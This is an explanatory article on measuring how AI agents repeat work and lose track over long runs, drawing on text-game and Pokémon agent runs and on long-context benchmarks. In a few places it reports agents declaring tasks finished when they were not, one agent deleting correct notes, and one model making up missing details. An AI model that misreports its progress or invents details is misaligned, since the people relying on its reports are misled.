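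A very loose rule would flag every message after the first to each supplier. It would flag 28 messages, including all four needless repeats but also 24 necessary messages. Comparing messages by meaning would reduce false alarms but not eliminate them, because a reminder means almost the same as the original request, and only the missing reply shows that the reminder is justified.

### What published measures count

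Researchers have used both strict and loose definitions of repetition. *DeLoop* (2026) counts an action as looping if the agent repeats an earlier action and gets an observation it already has. This rule excludes repeats that produce something new, and a program can apply it to thousands of runs. However, it would miss the second email to supplier 9 if either the question or the reply were worded differently. It would also count a second search of the register that again shows supplier 7's contract as unsigned, although the agent has good reason to keep checking until the supplier signs.

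*LAMB* (2026) instead defines an action as redundant if it is irrelevant to the task at that point, even if the command is new. It sorts redundant actions in ALFWorld, the simulated household, into five types: looking again at something already seen, unnecessary searching, unnecessary handling of objects, retrying failed actions, and repeating completed operations. This definition is closer to the ledger, but it covers more. For example, an agent that searches a drawer for a cup it is already holding is acting redundantly, even if it has never opened that drawer before.

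*LAMB* also shows how a low repeat rate can mislead. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks, 35.55% of an untrained agent's actions were redundant, compared with 9.45% for *LAMB*'s own method. A rival method, PABU, had a rate of 4.66% but completed only 61.5% of the tasks. According to *LAMB*, PABU stopped early on complex tasks, where redundant actions usually accumulate. A contract agent that gave up after the first session would also have few needless repeats, so the tester should report the number of finished goals beside the repeat rate.

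### Three patterns with different causes

Sorting repeats by how far apart they are and how the first attempt ended helps the tester work out what to fix. The tester can't work this out from the total number of repeats.

A **tight loop** is the same action several times in a row, or a short cycle such as walking back and forth between two rooms. The harness may be the cause. In tests with the text game Zork, described in Affine Layer's blog post *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, the model o3-pro kept retrying the same command while the harness filtered some of its commands. The loops mostly stopped once the filter was removed. The tester should therefore read what the harness returned after each attempt. For example, an agent may well keep searching if the register is offline and the search tool returns an empty list instead of an error.

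Tight loops are also the easiest pattern to detect automatically. Affine Layer ended a run when the model issued the same command ten times in a row. That rule saves money, but an agent alternating between "north" and "south" would never trigger it.

**A return to a finished interaction** comes after a long gap, as with supplier 9. The tester should check whether the first result was in the prompt when the agent acted again. If it was, the agent didn't use it. Otherwise, the agent failed to write the result down, keep it or retrieve it. Returns that cluster just after a compaction or at the start of a session suggest a problem with the summary or the handoff.

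**A retry of a failed approach** differs from the justified second attempt in the ledger because the agent has no reason to expect a better result. Sending the contract to supplier 10 again tomorrow is sensible if the mailbox is full, but needless if the mail server replies that the address does not exist. Wu and colleagues list repeated failed actions among the typical problems of long runs. This may happen because the agent's notes record what it achieved but not its failed attempts, in which case a reminder of those attempts might help. It may also happen because the agent has no better idea, and a reminder will not give it one.

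### Evidence from text games

Repetition is easy to observe in text games because the player types one command at a time and the game answers each one. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) tested chatbots on Zork I, a game in which the player explores an underground empire and collects treasures for up to 350 points. A script relayed the game's messages to the model and the model's commands to the game. The model could see the whole conversation from the current run.

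The study covered ChatGPT 5.2 with standard and extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 with and without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3. Each played for at most 500 moves, with either a minimal prompt or a long one based on the game's manual. Gerrits reports 40 runs, although five runs for each combination of model configuration and prompt would make 60.

The models earned less than 10% of the points on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, earned about 75 points. Neither the manual nor extended thinking made a clear difference, but five runs per setting are too few to rule out an effect.

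The game starts with a leaflet in a mailbox. All the chatbots opened the mailbox and read the leaflet. ChatGPT later tried several times to open the mailbox again, but it was empty. It also issued long series of similar commands that achieved nothing, which helps explain why it played many moves and scored the least.

Claude Opus 4.5 made a more serious mistake in one run. It went through a trap door that slams shut behind the player, then escaped from the cellar by climbing a chimney, leaving its possible treasures below so that it was light enough to climb. It then opened the trap door, went back down to fetch them, and was locked in again.

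Gerrits chose these examples as illustrations, and the study gives no rate of repetition. The long prompt includes a hint to open the mailbox and read the leaflet, and that hint stays in the conversation for the whole run. If ChatGPT returned to the mailbox in those runs, it may have been following the hint again. Comparing returns under the two prompts would show whether the hint was responsible, but the study doesn't report them separately.

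The low scores don't show that the models lost track either, because Zork is hard and Gerrits tested no human players. In *zork-bench*, Aiken (2026) ran similar tests with newer models and also invited people to play for an hour. Most models collected at most a couple of treasures in 500 turns and found fewer than half the rooms, whether or not they could use a map. People new to the game did no better than the models. The event was informal, but it suggests that much of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the puzzles.

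*TextQuests*, a broader benchmark that Phan, Mazeika and colleagues presented on the Hugging Face blog in August 2025, consists of 25 text adventures by Infocom, the publisher of Zork. Each model plays each game once with the official hints and once without, for up to 500 steps. It has no outside tools or notes, but the harness keeps the full history in its context, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. The score is the fraction of the game completed, as measured by a series of checkpoints.

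GPT-5 led the results from August 2025:

| GPT-5 on the 25 games | Average progress | Games finished |
|---|---|---|
| Without hints, 500 steps | 37.8% | 0 |
| With hints, 500 steps | 71.2% | 5 |

Hints nearly doubled the model's progress without shortening the history, so difficulty with the puzzles accounts for much of the low score. Another 300 steps without hints raised its progress only to 41.2%. Either repeating earlier actions or being unable to solve a puzzle could explain this plateau.

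Phan and colleagues describe errors that are more informative than the scores. As the history grew, models often treated an item as picked up when it was not, or walked in a loop. They also became more likely to repeat actions from their history than to form new plans, as Gemini 2.5 had when playing Pokémon. In *Wishbringer*, most models that had climbed a cliff struggled to get down again, although they only had to reverse the directions already in their context. The post gives no frequencies for these errors.

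An agent that mistakenly believes it already has an item skips a step it still has to do. Similarly, a contract agent might never ask supplier 7 to sign because it thinks it already has. The tester can also use the ledger to detect this error by looking for interactions that the agent claims but that have no entry in the log.

Repeats are harder to count in TextQuests because an agent can return to any earlier point in the game, which undoes everything it did afterwards. If this undoes the opening of a door, the agent needs to open it again, and the repeat is necessary. The tester would have to rewind the ledger to the same point.

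Newer models may repeat themselves less. In June 2026, James reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that agents using models up to Claude Opus 4.8 had failed his ten-room game, even with a saved map and a detailed memory. Two months later, Claude Opus 5 finished it in 76 turns, where the minimum is 48. James saw a good deal of unproductive looping in earlier trials and less as models improved. However, this is one person's impression of one small game, and he had changed the harness the night before the successful run.

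### Repetition while the history is still in context

An agent can repeat a finished interaction even when the record of it is still in the model's context, as happened with the mailbox and the cliff. A summary that dropped the earlier result is the obvious explanation when an agent repeats itself after compaction, but it doesn't explain these two cases.

There are several possible reasons. Gerrits suggests that a model may have trouble using the relevant lines when they are in the middle of a long context, a weakness that Liu and colleagues documented in 2023. A long history also contains many examples of the agent's own commands, and a model trained to continue text may continue the pattern. The history may also be less complete than it seems. In Affine Layer's tests, for example, the harness kept the commands but discarded the model's reasoning after each step, so the model could see that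 it had tried a door but not what it had concluded.

*DeLoop* compares the same model with and without its full history on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped at least once in 29.0% of tasks even with its full history in context, and in 57.3% when the harness summarized that history.

The number of looping actions per task, however, rose more than 3.5-fold under summarization. By that measure, most of the repetition under summarization went beyond what occurred with the full history. For this model, losing text made repetition much worse, but restoring the text would not have eliminated it. Larger models may behave differently.

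### When a repeat has effects outside the agent

A player who opens an empty mailbox loses one turn. At work, a second message to supplier 9 wastes someone's time, and a second contract sent to supplier 12 could do more harm, because if the supplier signs it without noticing, the department may have ordered everything twice. If the agent could also pay deposits, it could pay the same one twice.

An agent with a perfect memory could still make the same payment twice. If it requests a deposit payment and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, it doesn't know whether the payment service received the request. Trying again may pay the deposit twice, but doing nothing may leave it unpaid.

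A unique key for each request solves this problem. Programmers call it an idempotency key, and it works as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key for the intended payment and saves it outside the context window.
2. The harness sends the key along with the payment request.
3. The payment service carries out the payment and stores the key with the result.
4. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and sends no money.

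The key must identify the intended payment rather than each attempt to make it. If the harness creates a new key whenever the model calls the payment tool, a request repeated after three days looks like a new payment and goes through. A key built from the supplier, the contract year and the invoice number would be the same both times. A second deposit that the department really owes would have a different invoice number, and so a different key. If the same key arrives with a different amount, the service should report a conflict, because returning the old result could hide a necessary correction.

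Some services delete old keys, so they may not detect an agent repeating a finished request days later. Ordinary email has no such check on the recipient's side. The harness should therefore keep its own list of keys and refuse to send a message whose key is already there. It should save the key before sending. If it then crashes before recording the result, it can check the sent folder to see whether the message went out.

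Keys prevent the second payment but don't stop the agent from requesting it. The tester should log the blocked requests and count those that match a finished entry as needless repeats, since the same agent could pay twice in a harness without keys.

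## Reading the record of one very long run: agents that play Pokémon

A tester can easily keep a ledger of finished interactions for 40 emails. Agents that play Pokémon, sometimes on a public live stream, may take tens of thousands of actions over several weeks. That is too many to check by hand, so the tester has to decide which events to mark and which parts of the log to read closely.

### Why a role-playing game makes a useful record

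In the Pokémon role-playing games, the player travels through a region, catches creatures, trains them to fight, and wins badges by defeating the leaders of eight gyms. The badges and the errands between them are milestones in a well-known order, so anyone can see how far an agent has got without relying on its own account of its progress.

Facts from early in the game often matter much later. In Pokémon Red, for example, a ship's captain gives the player the means to cut down small trees. An agent that forgets this may be unable to reach a gym in a later city.

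The tester can also compare the agent's notes with the actual state of the game. The emulator, the program that runs the game, holds the player's exact location, items and badges in its memory. The harness should save these values after every action, even if it hides them from the agent, so that a program can use them to find false notes.

### What viewers of Claude Plays Pokémon saw

In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at Pokémon Red under the name Claude Plays Pokémon. The harness gave the model a screenshot and some text from the game's memory, such as the player character's location and the tiles the character could walk on. The model reasoned, often for several paragraphs, then pressed buttons or gave a pathfinding tool a destination. Its recent actions stayed in the context window until compaction replaced them with a summary. A knowledge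 base of text files remained after compaction, and a critic, a separate call to Claude, helped maintain it.

A critic can also spread errors. A developer who built a similar harness found that the critic usually helped but occasionally picked up a hallucination from the main conversation and perpetuated it.

When Anthropic released the model, it published a run in which the agent won three badges in about 35,000 actions. Bradshaw (2025), in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, estimates that this took around 140 hours. People finish the whole game in about 26 hours, though that figure comes mostly from regular players. In the stream's second attempt, a separate run of about 35,000 actions, the agent won only two badges. It spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels, where it walked in loops and tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten.

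For the third attempt, the agent had a new memory system with short-term and long-term files that it could edit and archive. It wrote notes on the route through Mt. Moon, lost a battle there, and woke up at a Pokémon Center it had visited earlier. It concluded that it had already got through the cave, so it deleted the notes. The better storage did not prevent this premature completion, and the ability to delete files made it unusually harmful, because the agent had to cross the cave again without its notes.

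Bradshaw blames weak planning and prioritizing as well as poor memory, and argues that a six-year-old would do better. One reader objected that people also get stuck on trivial obstacles, and recalled failing to leave the game's first room at the age of eight or nine. This is a fair objection to the comparison with children, but the agent was still wrong to believe it had crossed Mt. Moon.

By late 2025, the stream was running Claude Opus 4.5. A regular viewer thought the model was much better than its predecessors at using its notes and at noticing when it was repeating itself. If it wrote down how to do something, it could usually do it again, but a single false note could delay it for days.

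The best-known example took place in the headquarters of Silph Co., a company in the game. According to another viewer, the agent needed an item on the floor but was in its second week of searching the building because it was sure that it was not looking for one. It walked past items without picking them up.

Another long delay looked similar but probably had a different cause. The agent spent about 8,000 steps over four days circling a gym to find a way in. It had identified that it had to cut something, and tried to cut through the roof. It then spent more than 13,000 steps elsewhere, and when it returned, it almost immediately found the tree it needed to cut. The viewer attributed the delay mainly to poor vision and to the agent's fixation on finding an open path. If so, correcting the agent's notes would not have helped.

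### Annotating the log

Four kinds of event are enough to show where an agent lost track:

- **Note written.** The annotator records every addition, change and deletion, with the action number and the exact text.
- **Note contradicted.** This mark goes at the first point where the screen or the game's memory shows that a note is false. The annotator also records whether the note was false from the start or became outdated, as when a locked door opens.
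- **Goal marked done.** The annotator checks the game state at that moment.
- **Return to finished business.** The annotator applies the same test as for the supplier emails.

A program can find the edits to the notes and goal list. It can also check notes about locations, items and badges against the saved game state. A person still has to read notes such as "the captain is not on this ship" and decide whether a second conversation had a purpose.

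The number of notes on a subject is a poor guide to whether they are right. A viewer of the Claude stream observed that the agent wrote many notes about its wrong ideas while it was stuck. Once it tried the right thing, the problem seemed easy, so it wrote at most one note about the solution.

Suppose an agent has to find a key that lies on the fifth floor of an office building. This invented log resembles the search of Silph Co.:

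| Action | What happens | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 10,040 | The agent writes, "Someone will give me the key. Ignore items on the floor" | Note written |
| 10,210 | It walks past the key | |
| 10,300 | It marks "search the fifth floor" done | Goal marked done, falsely |
| 10,650 | It asks a guard about the key again and gets the same answer | Return to finished business |
| 10,900 | A worker mentions dropping the key on the fifth floor | Note contradicted |
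| 10,910 | The agent writes, "The worker may give me the key later" | Note written |
| 11,700 | It picks up the key | |

The annotator starts from the odd behavior, here the second conversation with the guard, and works backward to the earliest note that would explain it, which is the one at action 10,040. The annotator then works forward from that note and marks each action that makes sense only if the agent believed it.

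The agent found the key 1,660 actions after writing the note, but it would have needed some of those actions anyway. If it spent 400 of them on battles and healing, the note could have delayed it by at most 1,260 actions.

For the first 860 actions of the search, the agent followed a guess that nothing in the game had disproved. The contradiction at action 10,900 gave it evidence against the guess, but it fitted that evidence to what it already believed and kept searching for another 800 actions. A rule that the agent must mark guesses as guesses might have shortened the first part of the search. Shortening the second part would take a rule that makes the agent retest a note when new information conflicts with it.

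In the log, the agent declares a task complete too early and repeats work needlessly, but it doesn't forget any fact it had recorded. It followed its note, which was wrong, so a tester who blamed forgetfulness and reminded it of its notes more often might make the search even longer.

The trace suggests that the note caused the search, but the agent might have ignored the key even without the note. An emulator makes this easy to test because it can save the whole game and restore it exactly. A tester can restore the game and the agent's context to action 10,650, run several copies with the note and several without it, and compare how soon they pick up the key. For the copies without the note, the tester also has to remove it from any summaries that repeat it.

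In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger Qingze Hu (2026) describes a small local model that wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It relied on that one line instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu gave up on the run. Hu then added an instruction to treat notes as past guesses and to test any claim of being stuck. Claude Fable 5 did not get stuck this way in a later run with that instruction, but it is also a far stronger model, so we can't tell how much the instruction helped.

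### Why the Gemini and GPT runs can't be ranked

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 2025, and GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. The Gemini run took 106,505 steps, according to a viewer's account. This roughly 16-fold difference is not a valid measure of relative efficiency, because the two agents had different harnesses and their developers counted steps differently.

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, compare the harnesses as they were around mid-2025:

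| Agent | Information besides the screenshot | Notes and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, walkable tiles, state of the player's team | Knowledge base, summaries in files, pathfinder |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, team, money, tile colors | Goal tracker, notepad, map it built itself |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Positions of objects, tile properties, where it could walk | Notepad, map markers, tools it wrote itself, pathfinding agent |

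These differences can decide whether an agent gets past an obstacle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not distinguish trees it could cut down from other trees. According to a viewer who followed both streams, the Gemini harness read the positions of the cuttable trees from the game's memory and labeled them. Gemini's progress past these trees is therefore not evidence that it saw or remembered better than Claude.

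Times in hours are imperfect too. All three harnesses paused the game while the model was thinking, so the hours depend partly on how fast the company's servers ran. Sources also differ on how long Gemini's game of Pokémon Blue took. Karten and colleagues give 406 hours, while the viewer's account gives 813, but there were two attempts and the figures may belong to different ones.

### Shared milestones and a shared harness

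The PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition, was an attempt to make such runs comparable. In its speedrunning track, every agent plays the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader. An agent's score is the share of 15 milestones it reaches along the way, and agents that reach all 15 are ranked by time. The game keeps running while an agent thinks, so slow reasoning adds to any agent's time.

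Karten and colleagues also ran five frontier models in the same harness, so the models can be compared directly. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner needed 18 minutes.

The competition itself compared whole systems, since each team could build its own. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached all 15 milestones:

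| Team | Method | Time to first badge |
|---|---|---|
| Heatz | Language model writes scripts, which train a small neural network | 40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning, without a language model playing | 1:14:43 |
| Anthonys | Language model with pathfinding and a prompt for each phase | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guidebook, pathfinding and memory | 2:04:29 |

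Deepest came fifth by time but used the fewest steps of the six, 649 compared with 1,608 for Heatz. Its memory tool kept only what the agent had stored in the last ten conversation turns. The guidebook gave it advice for each milestone, including where to find the player's rival and which creature to choose. Its efficient play is therefore weak evidence that it could remember much from earlier in the run.

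Without any harness, frontier models made practically no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Agents using general coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex did better, but they often made false assumptions about their progress and lost track of the milestones. Karten and colleagues attribute this to a lack of durable memory and of detailed plans that the agent keeps revising.

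Karten and colleagues also describe typical failures for each family of models. Claude models followed false information for long periods once it had entered their context, Gemini models went back and forth between conflicting goals, and GPT models stuck to poor plans for hours or days. The Claude failure resembles the Silph Co. search. The paper gives no counts, so these descriptions are more useful for knowing what to look for in a log than for ranking the models.

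Annotation is still needed because the milestone score doesn't show why an agent was slow. An agent that reaches the tenth milestone late may have repeated finished errands, lost a battle or taken a long time to think, and it would get the same score in each case.

### Models in late 2026

Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), in *SpeedrunBench*, tested newer models on Pokémon Blue, all with the coding harness OpenCode. The agents chose their actions from screenshots, and the researchers counted the frames of the game that passed before the first badge:

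| Player | Frames to first badge | Compared with the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0 times |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 times |
| Kimi K3 | Not reached | |

Kimi K3 stalled early, around the point where the player receives the Pokédex, an electronic catalog of creatures. The other three models reached the badge in a general coding harness, the kind that had done poorly in the PokéAgent Challenge. This suggests newer models need less support, though the game and rules differed between the two tests. The result doesn't show whether newer models repeat less work, because the frame counts don't separate useless trips from slow but sensible play.

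Newer models have also finished whole games. According to Hu, Claude Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red. Anthropic then announced that Claude Fable 5 had completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. Anthropic did not publish the number of steps, the cost or the harness.

Hu tried to reproduce the start of that run. In each turn, the agent received only one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, a summary replaced the history. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Hu stopped at 2,000 turns, so the attempt supports Anthropic's claim only for the first of the eight badges.

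### When walkthrough knowledge looks like memory

At turn 78 of that run, the agent wrote in its notes that it planned to go to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219, so the agent must have known about it from its training data, which presumably included guides to the game.

If the agent had first written about the parcel at turn 250, when it had the parcel but might not yet have delivered it, the note would have looked like good memory. This is a problem for using famous games to test whether agents remember what they have learned, because an agent may lose every note about an errand and still complete it from its knowledge of the walkthrough.

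Telling the model not to use its knowledge of the game doesn't always stop it. Hu told the agent to trust only the screen and its notes, but it later recognized a minor opponent by his opening line and tried to recall his team.

An agent's prior knowledge of the game can also mislead it. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro confused two versions of Pokémon and expected to need tea where the game required a soft drink. An annotator might mistake such an error for a distorted memory of something earlier in the run.

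A simple check is to find where each fact the agent uses first appears. If the fact is in the agent's notes or actions before it is on the screen, it came from outside the run and should not count as memory. If it was on the screen first, the agent may have remembered it or may have known it already. Details that no guide contains, such as the nickname the agent gave a creature or the place where it gave up a search, are better evidence of memory.

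To find out how much the walkthroughs helped, Hu ran Fable 5 in the same harness on a little-known modified game, Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, released in January 2026. *The Brave Wanderer* (Hu, 2026) compares it with the FireRed run. Both games were Chinese fan translations, and both runs lasted 2,000 turns:

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge and part of the next route | Middle of the first mission |
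| Equivalent human playing time, by Hu's estimate | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Uses of the word "blocked" in the agent's text | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |
| Text produced | 513,000 tokens | 921,000 tokens |

The agent kept notes about as often in both games but made roughly a third of the progress in the unfamiliar one. It recorded repeated dialogue nearly six times as often there, which may be partly because it wrote more. Per token, repeated dialogue was about 3.2 times as common, and the word "blocked" was about 1.9 times as common. Some of the repeated conversations were deliberate, and the agent's use of "blocked" is not a count of actual collisions.

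One episode resembles a forgotten fact. At turn 456, the agent stood in front of a building that it thought looked like a Pokémon Center. At turn 1,570, it noted that a character in an errand was at the Pokémon Center, but it returned to its base instead of going there. By turn 1,968, its notes contained a guess that an unexplored staircase might lead to the building. Hu quotes the agent's reasoning at the first sighting but no note of the building's position. If the agent never wrote the position down, it failed to record the fact rather than forgetting a note it had made.

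This is one person's experiment, with one run of each game. The modified game also has a harder maze near the start, as Hu acknowledges, so even an agent without prior knowledge might do worse in it. The agent recognized the modified game's warehouse from the original FireRed, so the game was not completely unfamiliar. Hu plans a better test that would keep FireRed's appearance and rules but rearrange its map.

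Walkthrough knowledge also can't account for all of the success in familiar games. The models of early 2025 knew the story of Pokémon Red too, and they still spent days in Mt. Moon. An agent can know what it has to do next in the story without knowing where it is or whether it has already searched a room.

Fujinuma and colleagues made a related comparison between Pokémon and Tuxemon, a less popular open-source game of the same kind. Each of their ten models received a complete list of button presses that reached the first gym and had 200 attempts to edit it to reach the gym faster, rather than playing live. No model improved the Pokémon list by more than 1%. Two improved the Tuxemon list by 5.9% and 6.9%, while four never submitted a version that reached the gym.

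The models' rankings in the two games were almost unrelated (correlation −0.18). Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that results in a popular game do not predict results in an unfamiliar one. But with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive, and the Pokémon results were so close together that their order may mean little. Editing a list of button presses also doesn't test whether an agent can keep track of a game as it plays.

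### What one public run can establish

One well-recorded run is enough to prove that a failure can happen. In the third Claude attempt, an agent with a working file system deleted correct notes because it wrongly believed it had finished. Researchers can also use the log to trace how the failure developed, and a replay to test their explanation. Even without a failure rate, a developer deciding whether to let an agent delete its own notes should take that case seriously.

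One run can't show how often the failure happens, because results can vary widely between runs. In the PokéAgent Challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same harness.

A long run makes up for this less than its length suggests, because its errors are not independent. The small model that relied on its note about movement wasted more than 1,800 turns because of one incorrect assumption. Counting each of those turns as separate evidence would overstate how much the run shows.

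Public accounts of the streams are also selective, because viewers are more likely to describe a two-week search than the hundreds of notes that an agent used correctly. Improvements between models are hard to interpret because the harness changed between runs. Earlier models had failed in the Team Rocket Hideout. Before Opus 4.5 entered it, Hershey had removed some tailored prompts, which made the game harder, but had also labeled the floor tiles that spin the player around as obstacles, which made that building easier.

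## Deciding how many runs, how long, and with which controls

Testers need repeated runs to estimate how often an agent loses track. The length of each run matters because a failure that is rare in one session can be common over 20 sessions. To find the cause, testers also need control runs with one part of the system changed.

### Why the tester should vary the length

Suppose that supplier 4's current price has a 95% chance of surviving each session in the agent's notes. If the sessions are independent, the price survives 20 of them with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. An agent with a 99% chance per session looks only a little better in a short test but far better in a long one:

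| Chance of surviving one session | 3 sessions | 10 sessions | 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

Sorting ordinary runs by length afterward can't replace varying the length deliberately, because trouble makes a run longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task that requires 20 operations into a run of 80. Long runs would then look worse even if length itself did no harm. In the contract job, the tester can keep the same 12 renewals and price change, and vary how many sessions of other purchasing work come between that change and the contract.

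Independence is a poor assumption for an agent that relies on notes, although it makes the calculation easy. If the agent mistakenly changes a price in its notes from €42 to €46 in session 4, every later session inherits the error, and so does every contract or summary that uses the price. Some facts are also more likely to be lost than others. Suppose half of them are in a file that the agent never edits, and the other half each have a 10% chance of being lost in each session. On average, 95% of the facts survive the first session and 56% survive 20 sessions. If every fact had a 5% chance of being lost in each session, only 36% would survive 20. The tester can't predict the results of long runs from short ones, and therefore has to measure several lengths.

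Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's past errors cause new ones. In their task, a model looks up one number per turn and adds it to a running total. They rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose, even in very large models that were almost perfect when the history was correct.

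Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the measure counts an update as correct if the model adds the right number to whatever total it had before, so a model can pass at every turn and still report a wrong total. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, errors specific to long tasks made up 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model. The most common of these errors were steps that were correct in themselves but built on an earlier wrong result.

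An agent may also correct a bad note before it does any harm. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of causing an irreversible failure. If the agent never corrects errors, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without such a failure. With a 25% chance of correction per step, about 60% do. The numbers are illustrative, but the difference is a reason for the tester to log when the agent corrects a note as well as when it loses one.

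### LOCA-bench: the same task with more to read

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) varies how much an agent has to read while keeping its instructions the same. In one task, the agent collects final exam dates from a course website and an email inbox, then enters them in a spreadsheet. To make the task longer, a program generates more courses, announcements and emails. The benchmark measures length by running scripted tool calls that fetch everything the agent would need to read, then counting the tokens.

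The benchmark has 15 tasks at seven lengths, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task has five randomly generated versions per length, which makes 75 runs per model at each length. An end-state check decides whether each run succeeded. All seven models date from late 2025, so the scores in this selection of lengths are more useful for their pattern than for their level:

| Tasks completed | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
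|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.0% | 28.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 led by a wide margin at 8,000 tokens, but GPT-5.2 scored higher at 128,000 and 256,000, so testing only at 8,000 would not have shown which model did better on long histories. Part of the decline in scores at longer lengths comes from limited context windows. Claude's holds 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek's 130,000, and the harness dropped the oldest text when the history no longer fit.

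Some agents also stopped too soon. From 96,000 tokens on, the number of tool calls mostly leveled off even though the amount to read kept increasing. In one run, an agent had to find products that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200 products. It fetched the first 100, found no match and ended the task as if it had seen the whole catalog. A short version of the task, with every product on one page, could not reveal this kind of premature completion.

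In LOCA-bench, adding courses adds text but also adds searches and entries to get right, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of extra text. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) comes closer to isolating it by inserting blocks of text into a task made of trivial steps. The blocks did much more harm to a counter that the model wrote and reread at every step than to the work within each step. A contract tester could similarly vary inbox size and the number of sessions separately.

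Zeng and colleagues also tried several ways of managing the context at 128,000 tokens:

| Addition to the harness | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Compaction | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Memory files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Notice of remaining context | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Calling tools from code helped all three models. The agent writes a short program that goes through every page of results and returns only the relevant results, so the intermediate pages never enter the context. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Even if all 75 runs were independent, a score near 40% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

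### Six control runs

A low score at 20 sessions could come from the notes, the model, the harness or the task itself. Each of these control runs helps to separate them:

| Control | What the tester changes | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Every session starts without notes or history | Success that doesn't depend on memory |
| Full history | The prompt contains everything from earlier sessions | Losses in writing, keeping or retrieving notes |
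| Correct notes | The tester supplies accurate notes at the start of every session | Failures that remain when the record is right |
| Another harness | The same model runs in different software | The effect of the harness |
| Another model | A different model runs in the same harness | The effect of the model |
| Forced interruption | The tester ends a session partway and restarts from the notes | Errors in resuming unfinished work |

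The control run without memory should fail on anything that depends on an earlier session, as it almost always did in MERIT. If the agent still puts €42 in supplier 4's contract, it must be able to find the price somewhere else, perhaps in the register.

Giving the model the full history is a valid control only while that history fits in the context window. Mishra and Mishra recommend comparing each model's other scores with its own full-history score, because a model may decline to act on a fact for reasons unrelated to memory.

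Supplying correct notes throughout a run prevents an early mistake in the notes from affecting later sessions. If the agent does well with correct notes but badly with the full history, it probably has trouble picking out the current facts from a long context.

Changing only the harness or only the model can mislead, because the effect of one may depend on the other. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested models in two harnesses on 500 software problems, with ten runs of each combination. The table shows the average share of problems solved by two of the models:

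| Model | nano-agent harness | R2E-Gym harness |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 appear equally capable in R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train it, but Devstral-2 solves twice as many problems as DeepSWE-preview in the simpler nano-agent. A more elaborate harness can also lower a model's score. On LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 34.0% to 26.7% when Zeng and colleagues ran it in Anthropic's agent harness. The model delegated work to subagents without giving them the tools they needed, used up context, and eventually made up some of the missing details.

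The PokéAgent Challenge applies the fifth control by comparing five models in one harness. If the new model also writes the notes, the comparison combines the effects of better notes and better use of them. The tester can separate these effects by having one model write the notes for every agent.

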